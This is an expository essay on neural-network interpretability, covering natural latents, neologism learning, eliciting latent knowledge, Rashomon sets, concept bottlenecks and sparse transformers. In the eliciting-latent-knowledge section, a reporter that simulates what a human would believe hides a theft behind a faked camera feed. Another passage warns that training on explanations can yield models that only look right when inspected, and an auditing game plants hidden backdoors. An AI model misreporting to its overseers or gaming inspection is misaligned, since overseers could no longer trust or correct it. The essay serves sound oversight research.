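If a human concept is natural, any network that meets the theorem's conditions has the information for it somewhere among its own latents. The theorem also applies in reverse, so people who meet its conditions already have, among their own latents, the information for any natural concept a network uses, which would rule out one kind of ungraspable concept.

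The theorem's conditions are demanding, however. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ and agree on how to divide the world into those two parts. They may disagree about other things, but the guarantee doesn't cover those. It therefore doesn't cover the things advanced AI systems predict better than people can, and people will want to use these systems largely for those predictions. Natural latents also don't always exist.

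Even when the theorem applies, it proves only that a translation exists, and the translation might be extremely complicated. Someone with a complete record of every molecule in one region would have all the information about its temperature even if they had never thought of temperature. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that Alice and Bob would still have the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

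A natural summary is also not guaranteed to be small enough for a person to grasp. Wentworth's earlier Telephone theorem implies that when information passes through many stages, as in the children's game, only perfectly conserved information gets through in the long run. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* points out that the theorem doesn't limit how much information that is, and that it applies even to chains where all the information gets through.

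A reply in the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* accepts that some summaries are too large for a human brain, such as the DNA sequence typical of a kind of tree. People can still refer to such a sequence, reason about its properties and work out how to estimate it. This is a reasonable point about DNA, since biologists understand what the sequence is for and can leave the details to a computer. It is less reassuring about a network's concepts, because people who could point to a concept but not predict how it applies to new cases wouldn't grasp it in the sense that matters for interpretability.

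Other commenters doubted that learners converge on the same concepts, since even people don't always do so. Sailors who use traditional Polynesian methods track a voyage by picturing a third island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists took this island for an emergency refuge, but it can be imaginary. The traditional navigators had great difficulty with the bird's-eye maps that modern sailors use. Such cases suggest that a task can have more than one natural set of concepts, but they are compatible with explanatory optimism, because scholars eventually worked out what the navigators were doing. Another commenter noted that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and that people today may similarly lack concepts that a superintelligent system would find natural. Those concepts would be unfamiliar, but people might still learn them, as they learned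 to use zero.

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves that a learner can identify hidden concepts by comparing classes, without assumptions about what kind of concepts they are, if the classes are diverse enough. For example, a child who compares sharks with turtles can notice that both live in the ocean but only turtles have shells. "Identify" is used here in the statistical sense that the data determine what the concepts are, and a person might still find them incomprehensible.

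The mathematics of natural latents is also unfinished. Any finite number of flips gives only an estimate of a coin's bias, so the bias isn't strictly a function of the flips and counts as a "stochastic" natural latent rather than a "deterministic" one. Stochastic latents are relatively easy to look for in data, but deterministic ones have cleaner guarantees. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too, but an update to the online version of *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in the proof. The post that announced the result, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, now links to a follow-up from August 2026 with a new proof.

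### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that networks have concepts for which people have no words, and they propose creating those words. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* summarises their method, neologism learning, which they developed with Oyvind Tafjord. A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add a new word, keep the model's existing weights fixed, and adjust the new word's embedding until prompts containing the word lead to the kind of answer they have chosen.

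In one early experiment, researchers trained a new word on one-sentence answers, using Google's small model Gemma-3-4B. When they asked the model for synonyms of the word, one of its suggestions was "lack". They thought this was a failure, because they had hoped for something like "concise". But when they asked the model for "a lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe, it replied with little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Explicitly asking for a single-sentence answer didn't produce the same terse tone. "Lack" also worked to some extent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

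The researchers also asked Gemma for longer descriptions. After they had trained a new word on incorrect answers, Gemma described such answers as showing a complete lack of understanding of the prompt, and elsewhere as "a digital shrug". They check a description by putting it into a prompt in place of the new word and seeing whether the model behaves the same way, a method they call plug-in evaluation.

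Plug-in evaluation tests whether a description works on the model, not whether it helps a person. The word "lack" passed, but anyone who read it as a definition would have been misled, as the researchers were at first. People can control a model with a word without understanding the concept behind it. The word might still help them learn the concept, because they could use it to generate as many examples as they liked and check whether they could predict the next one.

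In both experiments, the researchers also chose the concept themselves, so they could tell whether the model's description was right. The experiments therefore don't show how well the method would work on a concept that nobody has, because no person could judge the description directly. The researchers acknowledge that they don't yet know under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

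### Trusting an AI translator

People could also use AI systems to interpret networks. Olah expected networks to become harder to interpret once they passed human level. Hubinger suspected that this was only because Olah had an unaided human in mind. With an "amplified overseer", meaning a person helped by AI systems, Hubinger thought interpretability might continue to improve, or at least plateau at a high level. AI assistants could do checks too large for any human team, such as going through 500 billion pairs of features. But then people would depend on explanations from systems that they don't fully understand either.

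The danger is greater if developers also train systems to produce good explanations. Olah and his co-authors once suggested training a model with human feedback on how it reaches its decisions. They warned that this might produce a model that merely looks right in the interface people use to inspect it. A change to the weights could improve the model's score for explanations either by making its workings clearer or by making the inspection less accurate, and the score alone wouldn't show which had happened.

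In a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu studied a closely related problem called eliciting latent knowledge. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still looks normal. The predictor's internal activity might well reflect the theft, because the theft affects what happens next. The owners want to train a second network, the reporter, to read that activity and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?"

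People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. At least two very different reporters would do well on those cases. A direct translator determines from the predictor's activity whether the diamond is there. A human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
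| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, where people most need help. If the fake picture also fools the people who label the training data, the human simulator will get the better score. Preferring the simpler reporter isn't a reliable solution either, because if the predictor's concepts are very different from human ones, translating them could take a more complicated network than imitating a person does. The report considered a series of proposed training methods and described a situation in which each might fail.

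Natural abstractions would help with part of this problem. If "the diamond is in the vault" is a natural latent and the predictor meets the theorem's other conditions, the information must be somewhere in the predictor. That might make it easier to find, but the owners would still need a way to tell whether the reporter was using it.

One way to test an AI translator is to give it problems whose answers people know. Olah's team did something similar with researchers in the auditing game. One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher then uses interpretability tools to find out what changed, without looking at the network's errors. Developers could set an AI translator the same task. If it correctly identified hundreds of hidden changes, that would be good evidence that it could find changes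 of that kind. It would be weaker evidence about concepts that no person has, because nobody would know how to plant them in a network.

People could also test a translator without trusting it, by checking whether its explanations help them predict what a network will do on new inputs. They would need to find out independently what actually happened. In the vault with the faked picture, the owners would need evidence besides the video, such as a second sensor that the thief had missed.

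## Whether a simple model can match a complex one

Breiman's random forests beat single decision trees on all ten of his data sets, but Rudin and her colleagues have repeatedly found simple models that predict as well as complex ones. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a rule learned from examples works on new cases, gives conditions under which to expect each result.

### Two sources of error

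People disagree about what makes a model interpretable. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) sidestep this question in their mathematical analysis by assuming that every model a developer could use is already labeled as interpretable or not. The developer picks the model that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples, either from all the models or, under an interpretability rule, only from those labeled interpretable.

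The error of the chosen model on new cases then has two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{approximation error} + \text{estimation error}$$

Approximation error is the error of the best model in the set. Estimation error is the extra error from choosing a model based on a limited number of examples, on which a poor model can look good by luck.

A restriction can never reduce the approximation error, because the best model in a small set can't beat the best in a larger set that contains it. But it often reduces the estimation error, because a smaller set has fewer poor models that might get lucky. The usual measure of a set's richness is its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that its models can label in every possible way. If a set can fit any labelling of 1,000 examples, a perfect score on 1,000 examples tells the developer nothing. With $m$ training examples and a VC dimension of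 $d$, the estimation error is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

Because of the square root, 100 times as much data reduces this limit tenfold. Here is an invented example, in percentage points of error, that assumes the estimation error itself shrinks at the same rate:

| Training data | Rich set | Simple set |
|---|---|---|
| Original amount | 2 + 6 = 8 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
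| 4 times as much | 2 + 3 = 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| 100 times as much | 2 + 0.6 = 2.6 | 4 + 0.2 = 4.2 |

With the original data, the simple set does better because the developer has too few examples to find the good models in the rich set. This happens even though the simple set's best model makes twice as many errors as the rich set's best model. With four times the data the two sets do equally well, and with 100 times the data the rich set does much better. Comparing them only on the original data would therefore give the wrong idea of how they perform with more data.

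The simple set wins in the first row because it is small, not because its models are readable. Dziugaite and colleagues acknowledge that many of their conclusions hold for any restriction, so a developer could get the same benefit from a small set of unreadable models. A random forest, which nobody can read, also reduces estimation error, by averaging out the chance errors of many trees. A fair test of interpretability therefore compares the readable model with the best opaque method, including whatever that method uses to reduce estimation error.

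The formula also gives only an upper limit on the estimation error. A set with an enormous VC dimension can behave like a much smaller one on the data that occur in practice, so we can't infer from a network's size alone that its estimation error is large. And when a set contains a model that makes almost no errors, the estimation error can shrink in proportion to $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt{m}$. This favours the rich set on tasks that only the rich set can nearly solve.

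### A readable form is not the same as understanding

Dziugaite and colleagues judge models in the form people write them down, and the same calculation may be readable in one form and unreadable in another. Suppose a model must tell whether a string of 20 binary digits contains an odd number of ones. A decision tree, the standard example of a readable model, checks one digit at a time. Changing any single digit changes the right answer, so the tree has to check all 20 digits in every case. It therefore needs a separate end point, or leaf, for each possible string, or $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ leaves. If all strings are equally likely, a tree that stops after checking 19 digits is right exactly half the time.

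A child can tell whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones by counting them. But a small decision tree can't do this accurately, so a regulator who accepted only small decision trees would reject every accurate model of the task. That restriction would lose almost all of the accuracy without helping anyone understand the task better.

The odd-or-even rule is very simple on a measure based on description length, such as the one that *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* compares to interpretability. But the length of a description depends on which words people may use in it. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines interpretability relative to a user. A model is interpretable to somebody who, given the same inputs translated into their own terms, would reach the same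 answers by their own reasoning. Checking this string by string would mean comparing over a million answers. If the person and the model both use the number of ones, which ranges from 0 to 20, the person has only 21 answers to compare, plus a check that the model counts correctly. The concept of the number of ones makes this shorter check possible, and a list of permitted forms might leave it out.

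Sometimes a short, readable and accurate model exists but takes too much computing to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of formulas with three parts, such as "(A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)", where each letter is a yes-or-no fact about a case. No fast general method can learn the best such formula from examples, even when such a formula fits every example, unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

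The problem becomes easy if the developer allows a longer form. The formula above is equivalent to a list of statements that must all be true, such as "A or C or E" and "A or C or F". Two facts in each part give $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ statements, but ten facts in each part give 1,000. A computer can learn such a list quickly, though the guarantee requires much more data and few people would want to read the list. The short formula is just as accurate in principle, because both forms calculate the same thing, but a developer who insists on it may never find it because the search would take too long.

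### Many models that are nearly the best

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) notes that the trade-off exists only when no accurate model is interpretable. In her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argued that many problems have so many accurate models that at least one is probably interpretable. She called the belief that accurate models must be uninterpretable a myth, at least for data whose columns already mean something to people.

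Breiman called this abundance of accurate models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four characters give very different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made the idea exact. If $\hat{L}(f)$ is the error of model $f$ on the training data and $\hat{f}$ is the best model of the kind considered, the Rashomon set contains every model $f$ with

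$$\hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta$$

where $\theta$ is a margin that the researcher chooses. If the best model gets 10% of cases wrong and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model that gets at most 11% wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all the models considered that belong to the set.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 possible models, 1% of which are nearly the best on new cases. The developer considers only a small class of simple models, scattered at random among the rest. Each simple model has a 1% chance of being nearly the best, so a few hundred will almost certainly include one. Semenova and colleagues calculate that their guarantee holds with at least 99% probability for a class of 526 models. If only 0.1% of the models are nearly the best, the class needs 5,156.

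The weak point is the assumption that simple models are scattered at random, which Semenova and colleagues themselves call artificial. Their other main theorem replaces it with two conditions. The error must change smoothly from one model to a similar one, and every good complex model must have a simple model close to it. Under these conditions, a large Rashomon set contains many simple models. But the second condition assumes most of what Rudin's opponents would deny. It fails for small trees in the odd-or-even task, where every tree with fewer than 20 questions is right only 50% of the time, so no small tree is close to the right answer.

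The argument gives a reason to look for a simple model but doesn't guarantee that one exists. It also suggests an easy test, which is to compare several quite different methods on the same data set. If they get about the same accuracy, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a simple member is more likely to succeed. The search may be slow, because the best small tree or short list of rules is often very hard to compute.

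*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a second paper from Rudin's group, argues that Rashomon sets are often large because many outcomes are partly random. Nobody can know from a prisoner's file whether he will find a job after his release, so even the best model will make many mistakes about who reoffends. If the best model made no mistakes, every model in a Rashomon set with a margin of one percentage point would have to agree with it on at least 99% of cases. But if the best model gets 35% of cases wrong, another model can get a completely different 35% wrong and be just as accurate. The Rashomon set can then include a much wider range of models, some of which may be simple.

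Noise also leads developers towards simple models directly, because it increases estimation error. A developer who tests models on held-out cases will see complex ones do worse than they did in training and switch to something simpler. Semenova and colleagues tested these ideas by flipping up to 25% of the labels in 12 data sets. On average, the number of nearly best decision trees rose as they added noise. They also compared trees and linear models of different sizes on 19 data sets, and found that the Rashomon ratio, the share of models that are nearly best, was higher for simpler models. They acknowledge that their evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental and that they lack a tight set of proofs.

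They reject the premise that opaque models are likely to be more accurate in areas such as criminal justice, health care and lending. That seems reasonable where chance severely limits how accurate any prediction can be. But the same reasoning suggests that simple models will do worse where there is little noise and the best model is nearly perfect, because only a narrow range of models can then come close to its accuracy.

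### Results on tables

The best-known case is predicting reoffending. Courts in parts of the United States use COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula and a questionnaire that covers up to 137 facts about a defendant. Elaine Angelino, Rudin and colleagues used records from Broward County, Florida, to search for the best possible short list of rules. Their list predicts another arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. According to Rudin, this list is about as accurate as COMPAS.

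Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found much the same in 2018 with a different simple model. About 45% of the 7,214 Broward County defendants in their data were arrested again, so always predicting "no" would be right 55% of the time. COMPAS was right 65.4% of the time, and a logistic regression that used only age and the number of previous convictions was right 66.8%.

This shows that the secrecy of COMPAS brings no visible gain in accuracy, but COMPAS is one commercial product and may not be the best a complex model could do. Dressel and Farid also tried a more flexible method with seven facts per person, which was 65.2% accurate. That makes it more likely that the data limits accuracy. All of these methods are wrong about a third of the time, and the Rashomon argument implies that simple and complex models should be about equally accurate on problems where errors are this common.

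In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues built a model to predict a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, using records of 14,199 patients with 46 measurements each. The model adds up a separate score for each measurement and for a few pairs of measurements. Doctors can view each score as a graph, for example of how risk changes with age. The researchers compared models by the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. This probability was 0.858 for their readable model, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for ordinary logistic regression.

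The graphs also showed that the model predicted a lower risk of dying for pneumonia patients who had asthma. This was true in the records, because hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. In the 1990s, researchers had decided against using a neural network on similar data because they had found the same pattern in a readable model and couldn't tell what else the network might have learned.

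Doctors could remove the asthma score from Caruana's model, which would probably make it slightly less accurate on the old records but much safer to use. Accuracy on past cases is therefore an incomplete measure of capability, and comparisons based on it alone may overstate what a hospital loses by choosing the readable model.

In 2025 Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven additive models of the kind Caruana used with seven common machine learning methods on 20 data sets. This breadth helps answer the objection that researchers choose to publish the cases where simple models do well. They tuned all 14 thoroughly, over about 68,500 training runs, which partly addresses Efron's worry that researchers put more effort into the method they like. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. An opaque method can still be the best on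 a particular table, and a developer who cares about the last half point of accuracy will want to try one.

These comparisons assume that people understand supposedly interpretable models better than opaque ones. Andrew Bell and colleagues tested this in 2022 with models for education and housing policy. They measured whether people could predict a model's output and identify its most important feature, and asked them how well they thought they understood the model. People understood the opaque models about as well as the interpretable ones. The researchers suggest this may be because extra information about a model confuses people.

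This result weakens the case for readable models if their only advantage is that ordinary users find them clear. It doesn't show that a random forest is as easy to check as three rules, because guessing a model's output and picking out its main feature are fairly shallow tests. Doctors might pass both without noticing the asthma problem. The advantage of readable models may lie more in what an expert can find in them, given the time.

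### From columns to pixels

Columns such as age, prior offences and asthma are concepts that people already have. Somebody chose to record them and left out thousands of other facts, so people have done much of the work of choosing useful concepts before a developer trains a model on the table. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) points out that decision trees and linear models assume this work is complete. It says the assumption rarely holds in practice and fails by default for images and text.

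A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, contains 150,528 numbers. No single number shows what is in the picture, and every number can change when a bird moves across it, even though the species stays the same. A short rule about pixels is therefore easy to read but can't reliably identify the species. In 1998, Yann LeCun and colleagues reported that a linear model got about 12% of handwritten digits wrong, even though the images were small and centred, while their neural network got less than 1% wrong. Short rules about individual words have a similar problem, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it.

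The other conditions that help simple models on tables are also weaker for photographs and text. Both exist in huge quantities, so estimation error matters less. A clear photograph of a robin also usually leaves little doubt about what it shows, unlike a prisoner's file, which leaves a lot of doubt about his future. The result therefore depends mainly on how good the best model in each set is, as in the last row of the invented example, and the rich set has the better one.

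Concept bottlenecks are meant to give images meaningful features like the columns of a table. One part of the network predicts the concepts, and a simple second part predicts the answer from them. In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tried this on knee X-rays and bird photographs. For the X-rays, the network predicted ten medical signs, such as bone spurs and a narrower joint, and then graded the severity of arthritis from them. The typical error in the grade was about 0.42 with the bottleneck and 0.44 without it, so the restriction did not reduce accuracy. The bottleneck model could also match the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data, as one would expect if the ten signs had reduced its estimation error.

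Doctors can also correct a bottleneck model's values for individual signs while using it, which they can't do with an ordinary network. When the researchers corrected the values for two of the signs, the model's error fell to about 0.3.

Identifying birds was harder. Koh and colleagues used 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the wing is a certain colour. An ordinary network got the species wrong about 17.5% of the time. The error was 24% when they trained the two parts of the bottleneck separately, and about 20% when they trained both parts together, which let training adjust the concept scores to help predict the species.

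| Task | Ordinary network | Bottleneck, parts trained separately | Bottleneck, parts trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee X-rays (typical error in grade) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Birds (species wrong) | 17.5% | 24% | 20% |

Doctors grade arthritis by looking for the same signs that the X-ray model had to predict, so the list of concepts nearly covers the task. The bird model loses more of the information that distinguishes 200 species, because it uses a list of only 112 attributes and makes mistakes in recognising them. How much a bottleneck reduces accuracy seems to depend mostly on whether people already know what matters for the task.

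Some of the good results also have a less welcome explanation, called leakage, in which a concept's score carries information beyond the concept itself. The first part of the network usually passes on scores between 0 and 1. Suppose the score for "yellow beak" is 0.83 for one species and 0.86 for another. A person would read both as "probably yellow", but the second part of the network can use the difference to tell the species apart. In 2021 Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. They gave a network only two concepts, whether a digit was a four and whether it was a five, and the scores still helped to predict whether other digits were odd or even.

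A person who reads the concept scores of such a network will think they understand a prediction when part of the reason is encoded in the scores' exact decimal values. Developers can prevent much of this leakage by rounding every score to yes or no, but rounding also discards real uncertainty about a blurred photograph, and accuracy may fall. Leakage might therefore account for some of the four points that Koh's bird classifier gained from training both parts together. If so, making species predictions depend on the named concepts alone lowers accuracy by closer to 6.5 points than 2.5.

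In 2019 Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues built an image-recognition network that compares patches of a new photograph with patches from training photographs, so it can explain its answer as "this looks like that". It was at most 3.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same type, and combining several of these networks made up most of the difference. But the network measures similarity using its own internal numbers, so two patches it treats as alike may not look alike to a person.

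A concept bottleneck also needs labels, such as which birds have which attributes, and developers increasingly use a pretrained model to produce them. Barbiero and colleagues tested three such models on a single concept, red. They made copies of an image of a digit in steadily deeper shades of red and checked whether each model ranked them correctly. The rankings often differed from one another and from the true order. For two of the models, swapping the positions of the two pictures being compared could change the answer. For one of these two, Moondream2, the researchers also compared its internal activity on each test picture with its activity on a few reference pictures sorted by redness, and this gave a perfect ranking. Moondream2 had the information about redness, but its answers to a direct question didn't reflect it, so a bottleneck trained on those answers would have learned a concept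 labeled "red" that didn't correspond to redness.

### Whether the trade-off is an artefact of design

The drop in performance on bird photographs might only mean that nobody has found the right design yet. Barbiero and colleagues go further and call the trade-off "an artefact of model design". They require an interpretable model to use concepts in the same way as its user, to base its output only on those concepts, and to combine them in a way the user can follow.

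Their own mathematics shows that these requirements can be expensive. Let $Z$ be the input, $C$ the concepts, $\hat{Y}$ the model's prediction and $Y$ the right answer. The mutual information $I(Y;Z)$ is the amount by which knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the answer. Since the model calculates the concepts from the input and the prediction from the concepts, information can get lost at each step but never gained:

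$$I(Y;\hat{Y}) \le I(Y;C) \le I(Y;Z)$$

If a photograph shows something about the species that none of the 112 concepts covers, a strict bottleneck can't use it. This is another form of the approximation error described by Dziugaite and colleagues, and no design can avoid it while the list of concepts stays the same.

Barbiero and colleagues therefore add a second component, the residual, which can use any information in the input that the concepts miss. In one example, the readable part recognises an apple by its roundness and size, while the residual can also use its texture. Texture might be the easier clue, so in ordinary training the residual could learn the task instead, and the readable part would stop learning. To prevent this, they train the readable part as if it were alone and train the residual only to correct it. Users can then switch off the residual to recover the readable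 model.

They tested the idea on small language models, with 4 to 10 million parameters, trained on simple stories and 623 concepts. A model that used only the concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model (lower is better). Adding a residual closed most of the gap, but the best model with a residual was still somewhat worse than the ordinary model, even though it had about 6 million parameters to the ordinary model's 4.2 million. They claim in their abstract that such models match ordinary ones "without making any compromise on interpretability", which is stronger than this result supports.

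The residual also breaks the second of their three requirements for the model as a whole, because the output no longer depends only on the concepts. People can understand the readable part as well as before, and changing a concept still affects the full model roughly as the readable part predicts, which is useful for steering. But the residual doesn't have to be understandable, and it may contain what an inspector would most like to know. The design mostly replaces a loss of accuracy with a gap in the explanation. In the language test that gap was very large, since switching off the residual raised the perplexity back to about the level of the concept-only model.

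## What it costs to train an interpretable language model

The language models that Barbiero and colleagues tested had at most about 10 million parameters, while the models behind commercial chatbots have many billions. Several teams have since trained larger language models that are interpretable by design and estimated how much computing they need compared with ordinary models. The estimates range from almost no extra computing to a thousand times as much, mostly because some designs make much more of the network readable than others.

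All of these models are transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Two kinds of layer alternate in updating these lists. Attention layers copy information from one token to another, and layers called MLPs work on each token's list separately. An output layer then scores every possible next token. Pretraining loss, in units called nats, is the usual measure of how well the model predicts. A loss of 2.8 nats means that the model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between $e^{2.8} \approx 16$ equally likely tokens.

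In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tried changing a single rule inside the MLPs. Their softmax linear unit multiplies each neuron's value by its share of the layer's total activity, on a scale that gives nearly all of the total to the largest values:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

In the design by Elhage and colleagues, strongly active neurons suppress the others, so the network gains less from spreading a feature over many neurons. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) describes the result as more neurons that respond to a single understandable concept, with no loss in language modelling. But Elhage and colleagues had to add a step that rescales the layer's activity to avoid that loss, and they suspected that this step let the network keep other features hidden in faint activity spread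 across many neurons. Later designs try to leave less room for such hidden features, and they have been much more expensive to train.

### Forcing weights to zero

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron is connected to thousands of others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

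Training starts with a dense network. After every step, the computer keeps the weights furthest from zero in each layer's tables and sets the others to zero. The share it keeps shrinks over roughly the first half of training until it reaches the target. A weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again, because the computer still calculates how changing it would affect the error. The researchers also allowed only about a quarter of the values at each point in the network to be nonzero at once.

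The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while the rest of the network was frozen at its average values. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. When they instead froze the circuit and left everything else running, the model did badly on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

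In one task the model has to finish a piece of quoted text. Python accepts single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The whole circuit has 12 nodes, meaning single neurons or other single values in the network, and 9 connections, and it works like this:

1. At the opening mark, an early MLP sets two numbers. The "quote detector" is positive for either kind of mark. The "quote type" is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
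2. When the text is ready to close, an attention layer looks back for the token with a high quote detector and copies that token's quote type.
3. A positive value raises the score of a double mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single mark.

Gao and colleagues spent about a day of one researcher's time on this circuit and each of two others. Their work on counting brackets is the best evidence that they understood what they found, because they used their explanation to predict new cases, which is a reasonable test of whether somebody has grasped a concept. A Python list can contain other lists, and the model must close the right number of brackets. Its circuit detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far, so the signal weakens as the text gets longer. The researchers predicted that the model would miscount the nesting in long lists, and it did. Dense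 models of similar ability made the same mistake.

These are easy concepts, though, and the researchers picked the three circuits because they looked simple. The third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or text, was only partly readable. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim ran a broader check on OpenAI's published model. They deleted one weight at a time, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed, and had another AI system write a short rule for when that weight matters. A rule counted only if it also worked on text the system had not seen. About 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled passed the strictest version of this test, compared with 0.4% in a dense model called Pythia-70m. Pythia was trained on different text, so a better comparison is between two models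 from Drori that have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. The rates were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one.

Sparsity helps a lot, but even in the sparse models most nonzero weights have no short description that holds up. People might still understand the role of some of those weights from a longer description or by looking at several weights together. Many of them also have almost no effect on the predictions. Among the weights with larger effects, about a quarter had a short description that held up.

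The main drawback of sparse models is the amount of computing they need. Gao and colleagues estimate that theirs take 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. With the size of the network fixed, removing more weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. But the researchers have had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. More training data improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

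The researchers do not expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. One alternative is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity between them. In a first test, they changed the quote type in the sparse model from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A developer could save computing power by training a bridged sparse model only for a narrow subject such as deception. The researchers also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Their twelve-node circuit for quotation marks is little evidence against this, because it handles a simple task.

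### Passing only a few features on

In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) leave the weights dense and restrict the network's activity instead. Their ParityTransformer has a bottleneck before every MLP. The bottleneck rewrites each token's list of numbers as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and the MLP receives only that sum.

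A sparse autoencoder produces the same kind of description, but from a network that is already trained, so the features it finds may not be the ones the network uses. An MLP in the ParityTransformer can use only the features that pass through the bottleneck.

Every layer needs a dictionary much larger than the list it describes. Conventional dictionaries would have increased one 1.3-billion-parameter model to 4.5 billion parameters. Larger dictionaries would have increased it to 14.2 billion, too many to fit in the memory of the researchers' chips as they had set them up.

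They avoided storing the dictionary by calculating each entry from its number. Every feature is a direction, written as a list of plus and minus signs. The sign at each position depends on certain binary digits of the feature's number, and is minus if those digits include an odd number of ones and plus if they include an even number. Feature 6, for example, is 110 in binary. A position that depends on the first and third digits gets a minus, because they include a single one. A position that depends on the first two digits gets a plus, because both are ones. A chip can calculate these signs faster than it can fetch a stored list from memory.

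A careful choice of which digits each position checks keeps the directions almost perpendicular. For a list of $d$ numbers, the overlap between any two directions, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical, is at most

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{1}{d}$$

For the larger model, with $d = 2{,}048$, that is about 0.04, and the method could supply up to $d^2$, or roughly four million, such directions. The network compares its activity with only some of them. It scores a small group, keeps the strongest, and then scores only the features linked to those, continuing for two or three levels.

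These directions are not tied to any concept, human or otherwise. The researchers hope that a network forced to use only a few directions at a time will learn to give each one a meaning. Their results partly support this. They compared the ParityTransformer with dense models that had sparse autoencoders attached. On three well-studied tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun for a name, they could change the ParityTransformer's answer by editing fewer features. But when an AI system wrote short descriptions of the features, the descriptions of the sparse autoencoders' features did better.

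Attention is also outside the bottleneck. When the researchers put a bottleneck in front of the attention layers too, the predictions were about as good, but the features were harder to interpret. The ParityTransformer's readable parts therefore don't explain how it decides what to copy from one token to another, which was half of what OpenAI's quotation circuit did.

Mack and colleagues trained the ParityTransformer on 20 billion tokens, then tested how few tokens a dense model of the same size needed to reach nearly the same loss. At 1.3 billion parameters, the dense model reached 2.828 nats after 3 billion tokens, close to the ParityTransformer's 2.808. The ParityTransformer thus needed 6.7 times as much text and took 1.22 times as long on each token, so its training took about 8 times as long overall.

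| | About 200 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for the ParityTransformer | 20 billion | 20 billion |
| Tokens for the dense model | 2.13 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Ratio of tokens | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Ratio of time per token (two levels) | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| Total training cost | about 14 times | about 8 times |

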